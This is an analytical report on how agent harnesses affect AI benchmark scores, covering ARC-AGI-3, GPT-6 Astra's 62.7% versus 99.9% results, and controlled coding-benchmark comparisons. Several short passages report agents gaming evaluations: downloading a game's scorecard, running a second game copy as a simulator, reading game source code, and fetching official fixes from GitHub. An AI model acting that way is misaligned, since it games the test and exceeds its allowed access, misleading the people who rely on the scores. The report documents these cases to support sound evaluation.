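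Replaying a game after learning it is a more serious departure from ARC Prize's test, which counts every action from a player's first encounter. The agent in *Kepler* (Wu, 2026) explored each game, wrote down a clean sequence of moves and had a script play it from the start. With Opus 5, the final attempts scored 100% and used 7,292 actions on the scored levels, but the logs contain at least 13,688 actions, excluding resets. Wu is unusually open about this and states that the score describes carrying out a solution after development, not learning a game on first exposure. If an agent used as many actions to learn a level as to replay it, counting both could reduce its score for that level by three quarters.

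Rodionov's spring study had stricter rules. Each agent had one playthrough, could not return to earlier levels and kept its score even if a technical failure cut the run short. Long runs are more likely to fail this way and tend to score lower, so restarting failed runs would have removed mostly low scores. GPT-5.5's 58.1% is therefore a more conservative measurement than the later scores near 100%, and progress cannot explain the whole difference.

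Coding agents also found information they should not have had. In one early run, Rodionov's agent appears to have downloaded a public scorecard for the game it was playing. In another, it seems to have opened a second copy of the game and used it as a simulator. Rodionov discarded these results and closed the loopholes. One of Wu's agents gained access to the games' source code and produced a perfect run, which Wu declared invalid.

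One model can also openly pass on what it has learned about the games to another. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 won all 183 levels and that a weaker model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, then scored 96.42% by learning from manuals GPT-5.6 had written. This is an interesting demonstration of teaching, but it is also what ARC Prize had feared, since Gemini's score depended on instructions for games that GPT-5.6 had already solved. Models may also have learned about the games in training. Fox and colleagues note that two of the models they tested came out after the public games, which might have given those models an advantage.

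### The hidden games

Strands Agents compared its 99.95% with Opus 5's official 30.16% and concluded that a great deal of intelligence goes unused without a harness. However, the two scores differ in the games tested as well as the harness, because the official score comes from the semi-private games. NVIDIA made the same comparison but warned that it did not measure AVO's contribution, since the reasoning settings and test conditions also differed.

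The harnesses made a large difference on the public games. Zeng and colleagues' models scored at most 20.2% there in the official setup and at least 86.1% with Schema. It is uncertain whether the advantage would be as large on unseen games, and ARC Prize has given conflicting accounts of how the two sets compare. In its April 2026 technical report, it described the hidden games as significantly harder for both people and AI, with mostly different mechanics. In its current testing policy, it describes the public games as harder and expects systems to score higher on the semi-private set.

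If the newer account is right, difficulty alone need not lower a harness's score on the hidden games. Harness designers' familiarity with the public games remains a problem. *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026), whose system scored 100%, calls for a "decisive next test" in which developers freeze a harness and then run it on games that were unavailable to them during development. ARC Prize can run such a test when it verifies an entry. For ARC-AGI-3, it allows a gap of up to 15 points between the public and semi-private scores. Every ARC-AGI-3 score on the community leaderboard still comes from the public games.

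## GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3: 62.7% or 99.9%

The near-perfect harness scores of July 2026 all came from games that anyone could study in advance. On 3 September, the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize published the model's results on the 55 semi-private games. The model scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, where it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% in the new Provider Adapter harness, which uses the memory features that a provider has built for its own models. OpenAI had argued for such features five weeks earlier, after its previous model did badly.

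### OpenAI's two settings

That model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8% on the semi-private games. The result puzzled OpenAI, because Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem in mathematics, and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders of OpenAI looked through its attempts and concluded that the harness caused much of its confusion.

The harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn. Sol could still see its earlier moves and the brief notes that went with them. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A 64-by-64 grid takes up at least 4,096 characters, so the conversation could hold at most 42 boards.

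Bigio and Sanders ran the games through the Responses API, the interface that OpenAI recommends to developers, with settings that kept the private reasoning in the conversation from move to move and compacted old messages instead of deleting them. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. It produced about a sixth as many output tokens because it no longer had to start its reasoning from scratch before each move. It also finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had passed the first.

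Bigio and Sanders estimated from ARC Prize's logs that the average human tester scored 48% on these games. The two settings raised Sol's score from about a quarter of that average to about four fifths. Bigio and Sanders reported only the combined effect, so it is unclear how much each setting contributed.

Schema and similar harnesses added code and planning. OpenAI's settings add neither and contain no advice about games. OpenAI trains its models to work with retained reasoning and uses both settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent. ARC Prize originally objected to harnesses because developers could build knowledge of the games into them, an objection that hardly applies to these settings.

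ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair, according to The Decoder. There was also a dispute over whether ARC Prize had used an older, OpenAI-style interface that lacked features available through Anthropic's. If it had, the shared setup handicapped one company's models more than another's.

### Six levels of effort in two harnesses

ARC Prize then tested Astra in both conditions at six levels of reasoning effort:

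| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Provider Adapter: score | Standard: cost | Provider Adapter: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

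The two headline scores come from different effort levels. At equal effort, the gap between the harnesses ranges from 36 points at the maximum setting to about 80 at the low setting. The 99.9% score is the best of six single runs with the adapter. The other five scored between 96.7% and 98.6%, so about 98% is a better estimate of Astra's usual score with it.

At every effort level, the Standard runs cost 1.5 to 2.5 times as much as the adapter runs and scored far lower. By contrast, OpenAI had raised o3's score by using 170 times as many tokens. ARC Prize compared the harnesses on the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both. On these, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.7 times as fast. The public and semi-private games have 480 combinations in all, so the comparison covers only the roughly one-third that Astra could solve with notes alone.

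With effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter, 34 points above its best Standard result. This complicates OpenAI's account of what went wrong for Sol. If "none" switches private reasoning off, the adapter had little or no reasoning to preserve, yet Astra scored 61.5 points higher than in the Standard harness at the same setting. Most of that gain would have to come from how the adapter handles the rest of the conversation, including compaction. ARC Prize did not test reasoning preservation and compaction separately.

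Reasoning effort mattered far more in the Standard harness, where the scores span 45 points, than in the adapter, where they span three. A model that loses its conclusions has to work them out again, so it benefits more from extra reasoning than one that keeps them. But the Standard scores don't rise steadily with effort. Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low effort, and ARC Prize doesn't explain why. Perhaps, with private reasoning off, the model reasoned in its visible reply, which the harness carries forward, whereas at low effort it reasoned privately and lost the result. Chance may also have played a part, since each setting was run only once.

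### Costs above the limit

ARC Prize's published testing policy limits spending to $10,000 per semi-private run, and all twelve Astra runs exceeded that limit. The cheapest cost $17,332 and the most expensive almost $50,000. The twelve runs cost about $358,500 in total.

ARC Prize does not explain the exception in its policy or in its account of the Astra runs. It updated the policy after Astra's launch to describe the two harnesses but left the limit in place. The leaderboard also still has a note that it shows only systems costing less than $10,000. Chollet was more open about o3's costly run in December 2024. In the statement Willison reproduces, he gave that run's score separately from the one within the limit.

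Donated credits are one possible explanation. ARC Prize accepts them from AI laboratories and calculates published costs from retail prices, so it could spend much less on a run than the listed cost. But the policy applies the limit to each run and does not specify who pays, and ARC Prize does not mention credits in its account of the Astra results.

The limit also affects comparisons with older models. A discussion titled *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* gives Opus 4.8's score as 1.5%, at a cost of about $10,000. If ARC Prize stopped the run because the money had run out, the score may understate what Opus 4.8 could have scored with Astra's budget.

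Astra's best run cost about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. If they finished 42% of the semi-private games, as they did of the public ones, each finished game cost about $35 including the $5 bonus, or about a tenth of Astra's cost. Testers' pay seems a fairer comparison than energy, which ARC Prize prefers, because a retail token price covers chips, buildings, staff and profit as well as electricity. ARC Prize calculates that the electricity equivalent of a tester's brain activity costs less than a tenth of a cent per game. Its definition of AGI includes human-like efficiency, which Astra had not reached on cost, although the benchmark score counts only moves, not cost.

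### Fewer moves than people

Running in the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than a typical successful player on 96% of levels and averaged 51.7% fewer moves per level.

ARC Prize found that performance was nearly all-or-nothing, because a leading model generally plays about as efficiently as a person once it infers how a game works. ARC Prize had expected models to remain less efficient than people even after they could solve the games.

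In the Standard harness, Astra depended on its notes because the harness discarded everything else it had worked out. ARC Prize found these notes unusually precise and dense. For the game s5i5, Astra invented a shorthand in which "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" recorded planned changes to two coloured mechanisms. In wa30, it wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", where "P" was its position and "empty" meant it was carrying nothing. Good note-taking may explain part of Astra's lead over Sol.

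ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, the Duke team's harness, with a sandbox where it could execute code. ARC Prize described what Astra built but didn't report a score. In tu93, a maze with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then others for combat and for moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against the board. ARC Prize saw no evidence that Astra tried to break out of the sandbox.

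Strands Agents reports that PRO-LONG, which uses searches of a game log, needed 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens than Schema and another specialised harness with similar scores. As with the adapter, better access to earlier work saved computation.

### The comparison that spread

In its launch table, OpenAI listed Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The two older models' scores came from the Standard harness. OpenAI said in a footnote that it had run Astra in its own harness, with two settings changed "to better match real-world performance", but did not say that the other two scores came from a different harness.

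Many readers saw only the scores. TNW admitted that its launch coverage had compared 99.9% with 7.8% without mentioning the harness, and that its follow-up had described human parity on the same basis. By contrast, Buntz (2026) led with the lower score on launch day in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*.

In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%. The two can't be compared with the adapter because OpenAI had not run Sol on the semi-private games with its preferred settings. Sanders, answering questions online for OpenAI, conceded that the published comparison was "not apples-to-apples" and guessed that Sol would score about 30%. He based this on Sol's 38.3% on the public games, which he considered easier. Sol did score higher on the public games in the Standard harness, with 13.3% against 7.8% on the semi-private games, though ARC Prize's current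 policy describes the public games as the harder set. Scaling 38.3% by the ratio of those two Standard scores gives about 22%.

Astra's advance over Sol is therefore very large with either harness. The comparison with Opus 5 is harder to interpret. ARC Prize had tested that model only at high effort, for lack of time, and OpenAI's table gives no adapter score for it. Opus 5 had already completed every public game with NVIDIA's harness.

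TNW's headline, which credited Astra's score to "a harness, not the model", overstates the harness's role. If Sanders is roughly right, Sol would still score 70 points below Astra with the same two settings. The harness raised Astra's best score by 37 points, but only because Astra could make good use of what the harness preserved.

### Launch figures that kept changing

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the launch post for Fortune. OpenAI had published the post shortly after 2 p.m. on 3 September, withdrawn it and put it back later that afternoon with different numbers. It told Forlini that the withdrawal had nothing to do with the benchmarks. Several figures changed again afterwards:

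| Figure | First copy | Later that day | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Sol, recent software exploits | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83%, then 87.8% |

OpenAI gave the ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6% in a draft it sent to journalists under embargo, and as 99.9% in the published post.

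A company spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact model version, scaffold and run. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, was not surprised, because these are usually still changing in the last days before a launch. He would like companies to state what they changed whenever they revise a score.

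Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, suspected "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning tests under different conditions to get the highest score. They also criticised the system card, the technical document that accompanies a model. They said it "doesn't even include the number of test items" for the hallucination test, so outsiders cannot judge whether a change from 4.2% to 2% is noise.

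The pattern of changes is inconclusive. Some made Astra look better, but the higher exploit score favored Sol, and two Anthropic models gained between one and two points on a health benchmark. OpenAI said the 11.5% for Sol came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy, which suggests an error more than a strategy. Both hallucination rates fell together and later returned to their original values, as one would expect if OpenAI had changed the test conditions and then restored them.

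In ARC Prize's table, Astra scored exactly 98.6% in the adapter at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort. OpenAI's launch scores are each model's best result at any effort, so the ARC-AGI-3 revision may just be a switch from the first result to the second. That would still be choosing the highest of several results, but it added only 1.3 points, much less than the harness did.

### "Welcome to the AGI era"

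Greg Brockman made OpenAI's AGI claim at a press briefing before the launch. According to a report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". On whether people might come to see Astra as the arrival of AGI, he told reporters, "I think it might be about this model," according to Axios. He closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." He was describing his own impression, and others who repeated only the last sentence left out much of his caution.

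ARC Prize saw "a noticeable step-function change" in what leading models can do, but its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote of Astra that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", as TNW reported. When the benchmark was released, Chollet predicted that a leading model would master it in about a year. He later noted that it had taken six months, according to remarks a reader quoted in the same online discussion as Sanders's replies.

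The psychologist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI claims, was more positive than usual about Astra. A forum post by gleem, in *On Progress Toward AGI*, quotes him as calling it "pretty impressive" and citing multiple reports that it was a genuine advance, though he wanted to see more. Marcus has long argued that AI needs symbolic world models, which are explicit descriptions of objects and rules that a system can manipulate, and he found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product now builds them. The Standard runs only partly support his case, because Astra wrote its rules in symbols but the same neural network wrote and read them, with no separate symbolic program.

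The rest of OpenAI's evidence fitted the AGI claim less well. OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, but TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* points out that OpenAI left out GDPval, its own benchmark for such work. On Artificial Analysis's broad index, OpenAI's launch table gives Astra 61.2, its predecessor Sol 60.9 and Claude Fable 5.1 65.7. Astra was thus hardly ahead of Sol on a wider set of tasks, despite having gone from a small fraction of the available points to nearly all of them on ARC-AGI-3. TNW reports that Astra improved on long projects in the firm's tests but did worse on a benchmark weighted by economic value.

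### Which score counts

The best argument for the adapter is that human testers could remember their reasoning from one move to the next, while a model in the Standard harness loses its reasoning after every move. ARC Prize's policy is to give people and AI the same procedure so that neither benefits from extra information. Neither harness matches the human conditions exactly, because the model has a place to write notes and the testers did not. But for a model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning, losing that reasoning seems to distort the comparison much more than having notes does.

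The adapter also doesn't play the games itself. It cannot run code or search for a route, and any developer can use the same features. The adapter score is the better guide to how well OpenAI's products can learn an unfamiliar game, because ChatGPT and Codex keep reasoning and compact long conversations in much the same way as the adapter. TNW objects that an assembled system earned the 99.9% while OpenAI sells a model, but OpenAI sells those two products as well.

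ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it gives every company's model the same interface. Companies build different memory features, so if each model used its own, the ranking would reflect the quality of the features as well as the models. ARC Prize also still expects a future AGI to manage under these minimal conditions. That is reasonable, because deciding what to write down is useful in any long task.

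Another advantage of visible notes is that outsiders can read them. ARC Prize cannot see the reasoning that the adapter preserves, so it cannot check what Astra carried from one move to the next.

A shared interface may still not be neutral. The Standard harness favours models that reason in visible notes over those that reason privately, and a company could raise its score by training a model to write better notes without making it any better at games. Anyone ranking models would do best to check both conditions, since a lead that appears in only one may reflect how a model stores its reasoning. ARC Prize now plans to report both scores side by side.

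OpenAI is moving away from relying on compaction alone. It acknowledged at Astra's launch that each summary can lose details, such as why an attempted fix failed. A new option in Codex lets Astra keep notes across context windows and search the older ones. The kind of note-taking that the Standard harness tests may therefore become a normal part of the product, though with a searchable history added.

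### Later models

Other companies soon reached similar scores. ARC Prize's *Results* lists these for October and November 2026:

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100.00% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 91.3% | 97.46% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61.3% | 2.82% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.55% |

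The results table has a single column for ARC-AGI-3 and does not list the harness used for the scores. The top four scores are close to Astra's results with the Provider Adapter harness and far above its Standard results, so they probably come from the Provider Adapter too. If so, they do not show how these models would do with notes alone.

The smaller models fall far behind on the games even when they do well on the puzzles. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small solved four fifths of ARC-AGI-2 but scored under 3% on ARC-AGI-3. The wide gap between the two groups fits the all-or-nothing pattern ARC Prize saw in Astra's play. But if ARC Prize tested the smaller models only in the Standard harness, part of that gap comes from the harness.

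## Controlled comparisons of harnesses

A new model is often tested at launch with a different harness, reasoning effort and budget from its predecessor, so a higher score could come from any of these changes or from the model itself. Several experiments in 2026 separated these causes by changing the harness while keeping the model fixed, or changing the model while keeping the harness fixed. The effect of the harness ranged from undetectable to more than 50 points.

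### Four versions of one ARC-AGI-3 agent

Some of the harnesses that came close to 100% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games made the model write each game's rules as a program, but they combined this with other techniques. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, built four versions of one agent, each adding a requirement to the one before:

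- Textual: the model keeps a written description of the game's rules.
- Executable: it must also write the rules as a program, with code for planning moves.
- Simplification: the harness regularly asks it to simplify the program, for example by replacing special cases with a general rule.
- Verification: the program must follow a fixed structure and reproduce every recorded grid exactly, and the model gets tools for checking this.

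All four versions ran in OpenAI's Codex and could use Python. Rodionov tested each version with two models at two levels of reasoning effort. Each combination played each of the 25 public games once, for a total of 400 playthroughs.

| Model and effort | Textual | Executable | Simplification | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2% | 33.5% | 30.6% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7% | 44.7% | 53.1% | 53.7% |
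| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9% | 51.2% | 58.4% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5% | 69.7% | 73.1% | 74.8% |

Replacing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 raised the score by at least 17.6 points in every matched comparison. The largest gap between two versions with the same model and effort was 14.5 points. Raising the effort added about 14 points on average.

The verification version scored highest in every setting, but at extra-high effort it led by less than two points. One bad game could produce a difference of that size, because a 95-point swing in one game moves the 25-game average by almost four points. On the game r11l, this version scored 4.8% with GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort and between 48% and 100% in its other three settings.

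Requiring a program lowered GPT-5.5's score at both effort levels, perhaps because maintaining the program distracted the model from playing. In a follow-up with GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, even the textual version finished all 183 levels and scored 96.0%, compared with 98.8% with verification. A strong model therefore does not need to write the rules as a program, although Sol came out after the public games and its training data may have included them.

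All four versions of the harness could run code and keep files, so these results don't show that the harness is unimportant. In OpenAI's two-settings study, Sol scored 38.3% on the same games without code execution. The two tests differ in other ways, but the gap of more than 50 points between them suggests that being able to run code matters far more than the instructions Rodionov varied.

### Models that write their own harnesses

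ARC Prize had objected that a harness can contain its designer's intelligence. Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, addressed this by having models do the design work. Both had helped to build Tycho, one of the harnesses that scored 100% on the public games. Their experiment had four stages:

1. The model starts with documentation of the games' rules and interface, a way to call itself during play, and OpenCode, a general-purpose coding harness. The instructions do not suggest a design for the game-playing harness.
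2. The model writes that harness, which then plays five development games using the same model.
3. The model receives the code, game records, scores and costs, and may revise anything. It has two opportunities to do this.
4. All three versions play 20 other public games, and the model never receives those results.

Nine combinations of model and reasoning effort each went through this process three times. Nobody edited any of the 27 resulting harnesses. The first versions averaged 24.5% on the 20 held-out games, with scores from 0% to 97.1%. The final versions varied just as widely:

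| Model and effort | Final scores of its three harnesses |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 92.6% to 97.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 22.0% to 54.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 12.7% to 53.6% |
| Claude Opus 5, extra high | 36.4% to 46.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, high | 2.5% to 26.5% |
| Claude Fable 5, high | 13.8% to 31.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, high | 0.5% to 1.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, high | 0.3% to 1.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high | 0.1% to 0.8% |

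If a model designs its own harness, the ingenuity of the harness is evidence of the model's ability. No person had worked out a strategy for Astra, so its results answer much of ARC Prize's objection. People still supplied the documentation, the coding harness and five practice games, which ARC Prize's human testers did not get. Like Sol, Astra may also have seen the public games in training.

For other models, human design apparently mattered a great deal. Opus 5 scored 100% in Tycho, but the harnesses it built itself averaged 40.0% at the same effort level. The 60-point gap overstates the value of human engineering because Tycho's developers used all the public games to choose among designs. Tycho also called its model hundreds of times in each game, whereas Opus 5's harnesses relied mainly on code written in advance and called the model only 14 to 18 times.

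Because the same model builds the harness and plays the games, a low score could reflect weakness at either task. Lehmann and Vahdati therefore swapped some harnesses between models. Sol's harnesses did not help Terra or Luna, which suggests that those two models were too weak as players. Scores with Sonnet 5's harnesses stayed near zero even when Sol played, so the harnesses caused the low scores there.

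The models were less successful at improving their harnesses than at building them. Two revisions raised the average score by 8.4 points on the development games but by 2.8 points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to 7.4) on the held-out games. Twelve of the 27 final harnesses scored below their first versions. The instructions allowed a model to keep its existing harness, but none ever did. Choosing the version that scored best on the development games would have raised the held-out gain to 4.5 points, though Lehmann and Vahdati devised that rule after seeing the results.

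### Coding with limited memory

Most other controlled experiments use programming tasks, especially SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from public software projects. An agent has to change the code so that failing tests pass. As it searches files and runs tests, the output can fill the model's context window.

*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two configurations of a harness called Yuj. The control showed the model the full conversation and stopped when it no longer fit in the context window. The alternative shortened old tool results as the window filled, keeping their beginnings and ends, and left the four newest results intact. It also intervened when the model kept repeating a failing command. Both configurations used the open model Qwen3.6 on the same 169 tasks, with a limit of eight minutes per attempt.

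| Context window, in tokens | Solved by control | Solved with shortening |
|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 43 | 72 |
| 43,008 | 76 | 87 |
| 262,144 | 102 | 101 |

The control solved 59 fewer tasks with the smallest window than with the largest, and the alternative configuration recovered about half of that loss. It also helped three other models, including Devstral, which went from 22 solved tasks to 53. When the window was large, the alternative configuration made no detectable difference to the number of tasks Qwen3.6 solved.

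The gain in the small window came with more turns. Qwen3.6 took 6,517 turns with shortening and 3,280 without it, largely because the control often filled its window and stopped early. A stronger control would have restarted with an empty window and used the remaining time for another attempt.

Fan and colleagues found the same dependence on memory with four other models. On SWE-bench Verified, managing the context raised the average success rate by 35.7 points with a 32,000-token window but by only 2.7 points with 128,000 tokens. Without context management, overflow ended 79% of runs with the smallest window and 9% with the largest.

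The strongest models lost the most when they ran out of context. In the smallest context window, summarising old messages raised the largest Nemotron-3 model's score from 6.4% to 58.4%, but the smallest Nemotron-3 model's score only from 9.4% to 23.8%. The small model would have failed many of those tasks even with unlimited context.

Planning aids and specialised tools had the opposite pattern, raising the smallest Nemotron-3 model's score on SWE-bench Verified and lowering the largest's. Maintaining a written plan gained the smallest model 11.6 points. The largest lost two points, though its costs fell by 30%. Replacing the tools for reading and editing files with a plain command line cut the smallest model's score from 25.2% to 10.2%, because it kept calling tools that no longer existed. The largest model's score rose from 65.8% to 69.4% at less than half the cost.

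Model strength does not fully explain these results, because even a capable model can depend on an interface that suits it. Mistral Medium 3.5 was the best of the four with the full set of tools, at 68.6%, but fell to 45.4% with only the command line. In nearly a third of those command-line runs, it never edited a file.

### Swapping the harness or repeating the run

*Pairing Matters* (Zhao, Poskitt and Lo, 2026) compared whole harnesses, as a company choosing a coding agent must, whereas Fan and Lewis changed parts of a harness. It tested six open-source harnesses with three small models on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The number of tasks a model solved varied by up to 44 between harnesses, and the best harness depended on the model. Qwen3-Coder-Next solved 63 tasks with OpenHands and 22 with SWE-agent, while GLM-4.7-Flash solved 42 with OpenHands and 51 with SWE-agent.

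Each combination ran only once, so chance could explain some of the smaller gaps. Liu and Han (2026) addressed this in *What Does a Harness Buy?* by repeating runs with nothing changed. They tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness whose only tool is a command line. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, repeating a run typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, from success to failure or the reverse. Switching harnesses also changed 13%, while switching models changed 26%.

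No harness led consistently. For Claude Opus 5.5, three runs with Claude Code solved 36, 37 and 36 of the hard tasks, compared with 37 for mini-SWE-agent and 38 for OpenCode. On a larger set of 445 easier tasks, the data ruled out a difference of more than five points in eight of 12 comparisons. Even this set could not reliably detect differences smaller than about five points, and some published gains are smaller than that.

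There were exceptions. OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by eight or nine points with one Qwen model, but led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with a DeepSeek model. The Qwen deficit probably arose because OpenCode, unlike Claude Code, did not ask the model to continue when its reply reached the maximum length. This ended 34 OpenCode runs, 33 of which failed. OpenCode scored higher when the limit was raised, but the gain could have been due to chance.

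How well a harness connects to a benchmark can matter even more. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one. They also discarded their own early runs with internet access because 71% of attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the official fix from GitHub.

The results from Zhao and colleagues fit this pattern better than their headline figure of 44 points suggests. Both studies included OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. In Zhao's tests, these two harnesses were four tasks apart with Qwen3-Coder-Next and two apart with GLM-4.7-Flash, but 22 apart with Devstral. Established harnesses thus often perform alike, but occasionally one does much worse with a particular model.

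A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete about half the time. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), from METR, the nonprofit that developed this measure, compared the AI companies' coding products with METR's own simpler harnesses. Claude Code did not appear to outperform them for Claude Opus 4.5, nor did Codex for GPT-5, although the harness might be expected to matter more on longer tasks, where there is more to remember and more can go wrong.

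*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used even longer tasks. Agents had two to 12 hours to improve a piece of software or a machine-learning model, and an automatic grader scored their work from zero to one. Three models attempted 36 tasks three times each in Claude Code, in OpenCode and in the harness made by the model's developer. For Claude Opus 4.7, the developer's harness was Claude Code. The ranking of the models did not change with the harness.

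The harness affected consistency more than peak performance. For each model, the average of its best scores varied by at most 0.035 between harnesses, but Kimi K2.7 Code's average over all attempts was 0.055 higher in its developer's harness than in Claude Code. Unlike Lewis's control, these harnesses all had ways to handle a growing history, which may be why task length alone had no large effect.

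Li and colleagues also had one model revise Claude Code's instructions and controls for another model. This raised the average score by 0.12 on the three tasks used for the revisions and by 0.06 on similar tasks, with no clear gain on unrelated ones. As with the self-built ARC harnesses, the gains were smaller outside the practice tasks.

### Comparing systems at equal cost

A harness may improve a score by making better use of the model or simply by using it more. *AI Agents That Matter*, by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, proposed telling these apart by plotting each system's score against its cost. A system is ruled out if another scores higher and costs no more. The remaining systems form the "Pareto frontier", which shows the best available score at each level of spending. Kapoor and colleagues later applied this method in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares models and harnesses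 across several benchmarks.

Rodionov's GPT-5.5 results show how this can change a conclusion. Cost here is a weighted count of tokens, in which text the model reads counts for less than text it writes:

| Effort and version | Score | Cost, in millions of weighted tokens |
|---|---|---|
| High, textual | 58.9% | 63 |
| High, verification | 65.6% | 205 |
| Extra high, textual | 72.5% | 68 |
| Extra high, verification | 74.8% | 222 |

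Verification adds almost seven points at high effort, but raising the textual version's effort to extra-high adds twice as much at a third of the cost of verification. At extra-high effort, verification adds only two points and triples the cost, so it is worth choosing only if those two points justify the expense.

Taking cost into account can also reverse a ranking of models. In Li and colleagues' main test, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 0.739 per attempt at about $90, while GPT-5.5 averaged 0.663 at $16.50. Three attempts by GPT-5.5 would cost about $50, and keeping the best of the three gave an average of 0.772. This strategy relies on the tasks' automatic grader to choose the best attempt, so a buyer without such a grader might still prefer Opus.

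A self-built harness can also be cheap to run. One that Astra built scored 92.6% on Lehmann and Vahdati's 20 held-out games for about $12 a game, while ARC Prize's 99.9% run cost about $342 a game. The two runs used different games, and the $12 excludes the cost of building the harness. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that much of ARC Prize's spending went on reasoning that code could have replaced.

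A harness that costs less to run is not always more efficient, because its score may also fall. In Lehmann and Vahdati's experiment, 18 of the 27 final harnesses cost less to run than the first versions, but nine of those 18 also scored lower. One of Sol's harnesses went from $31 to $7 a game, while its score fell from 44.0% to 22.0%.

Liu and Han tried to equalise token use after the runs were complete. Their three harnesses had scored within 0.2 points of one another with a DeepSeek model on the 445 easier tasks. When they counted any attempt in which the model had written more than about 7,900 tokens as a failure, Claude Code's score fell to 53.5%, OpenCode's to 49.2% and mini-SWE-agent's to 33.7%. This penalises harnesses that use more tokens, but it does not show how they would perform under a real limit, since an agent given the limit in advance might work differently.

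None of these experiments set an equal budget in advance and compared each harness with repeated attempts by a simpler one. That test would show most directly whether a harness does more than use extra computation. The cost differences still matter to users. With one model, GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost about three times as much per solved task as OpenCode, with no detectable gain in success.

### When the harness makes a large difference

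Many of the largest effects occur when a harness prevents the model from continuing its work because the context window overflows, a reply is too long, or the expected tools are missing. The gap between Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 has a similar cause. Once a harness avoids these problems, switching to another often makes little difference, as the comparisons of commercial coding products showed.

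This also explains why both weak and strong models can be sensitive to the harness. Weak models need help with planning and using tools, while strong models often don't but lose more when a harness cuts them off. Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi kept their ranking on tasks lasting many hours because no harness in that test cut off only one of them.

Some harnesses add something the model was not already doing. The refinement loops on ARC-AGI-2 could run a program and check it exactly against the examples, and Opus 5 got much further on the public games with human-designed harnesses than with harnesses it designed itself. Rodionov's results with Sol suggest that such additions help less as models improve.

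## Contests with fixed hardware and no internet

A simple way to equalise budgets is to run every system on the same computer for the same time. The yearly ARC Prize contests do this on Kaggle. They also cut the computer off from the internet, so each entry can use only what fits on it. The winning entry in 2025 solved 24% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and the 2026 winner solved 91% on the same hardware.

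### One sealed machine

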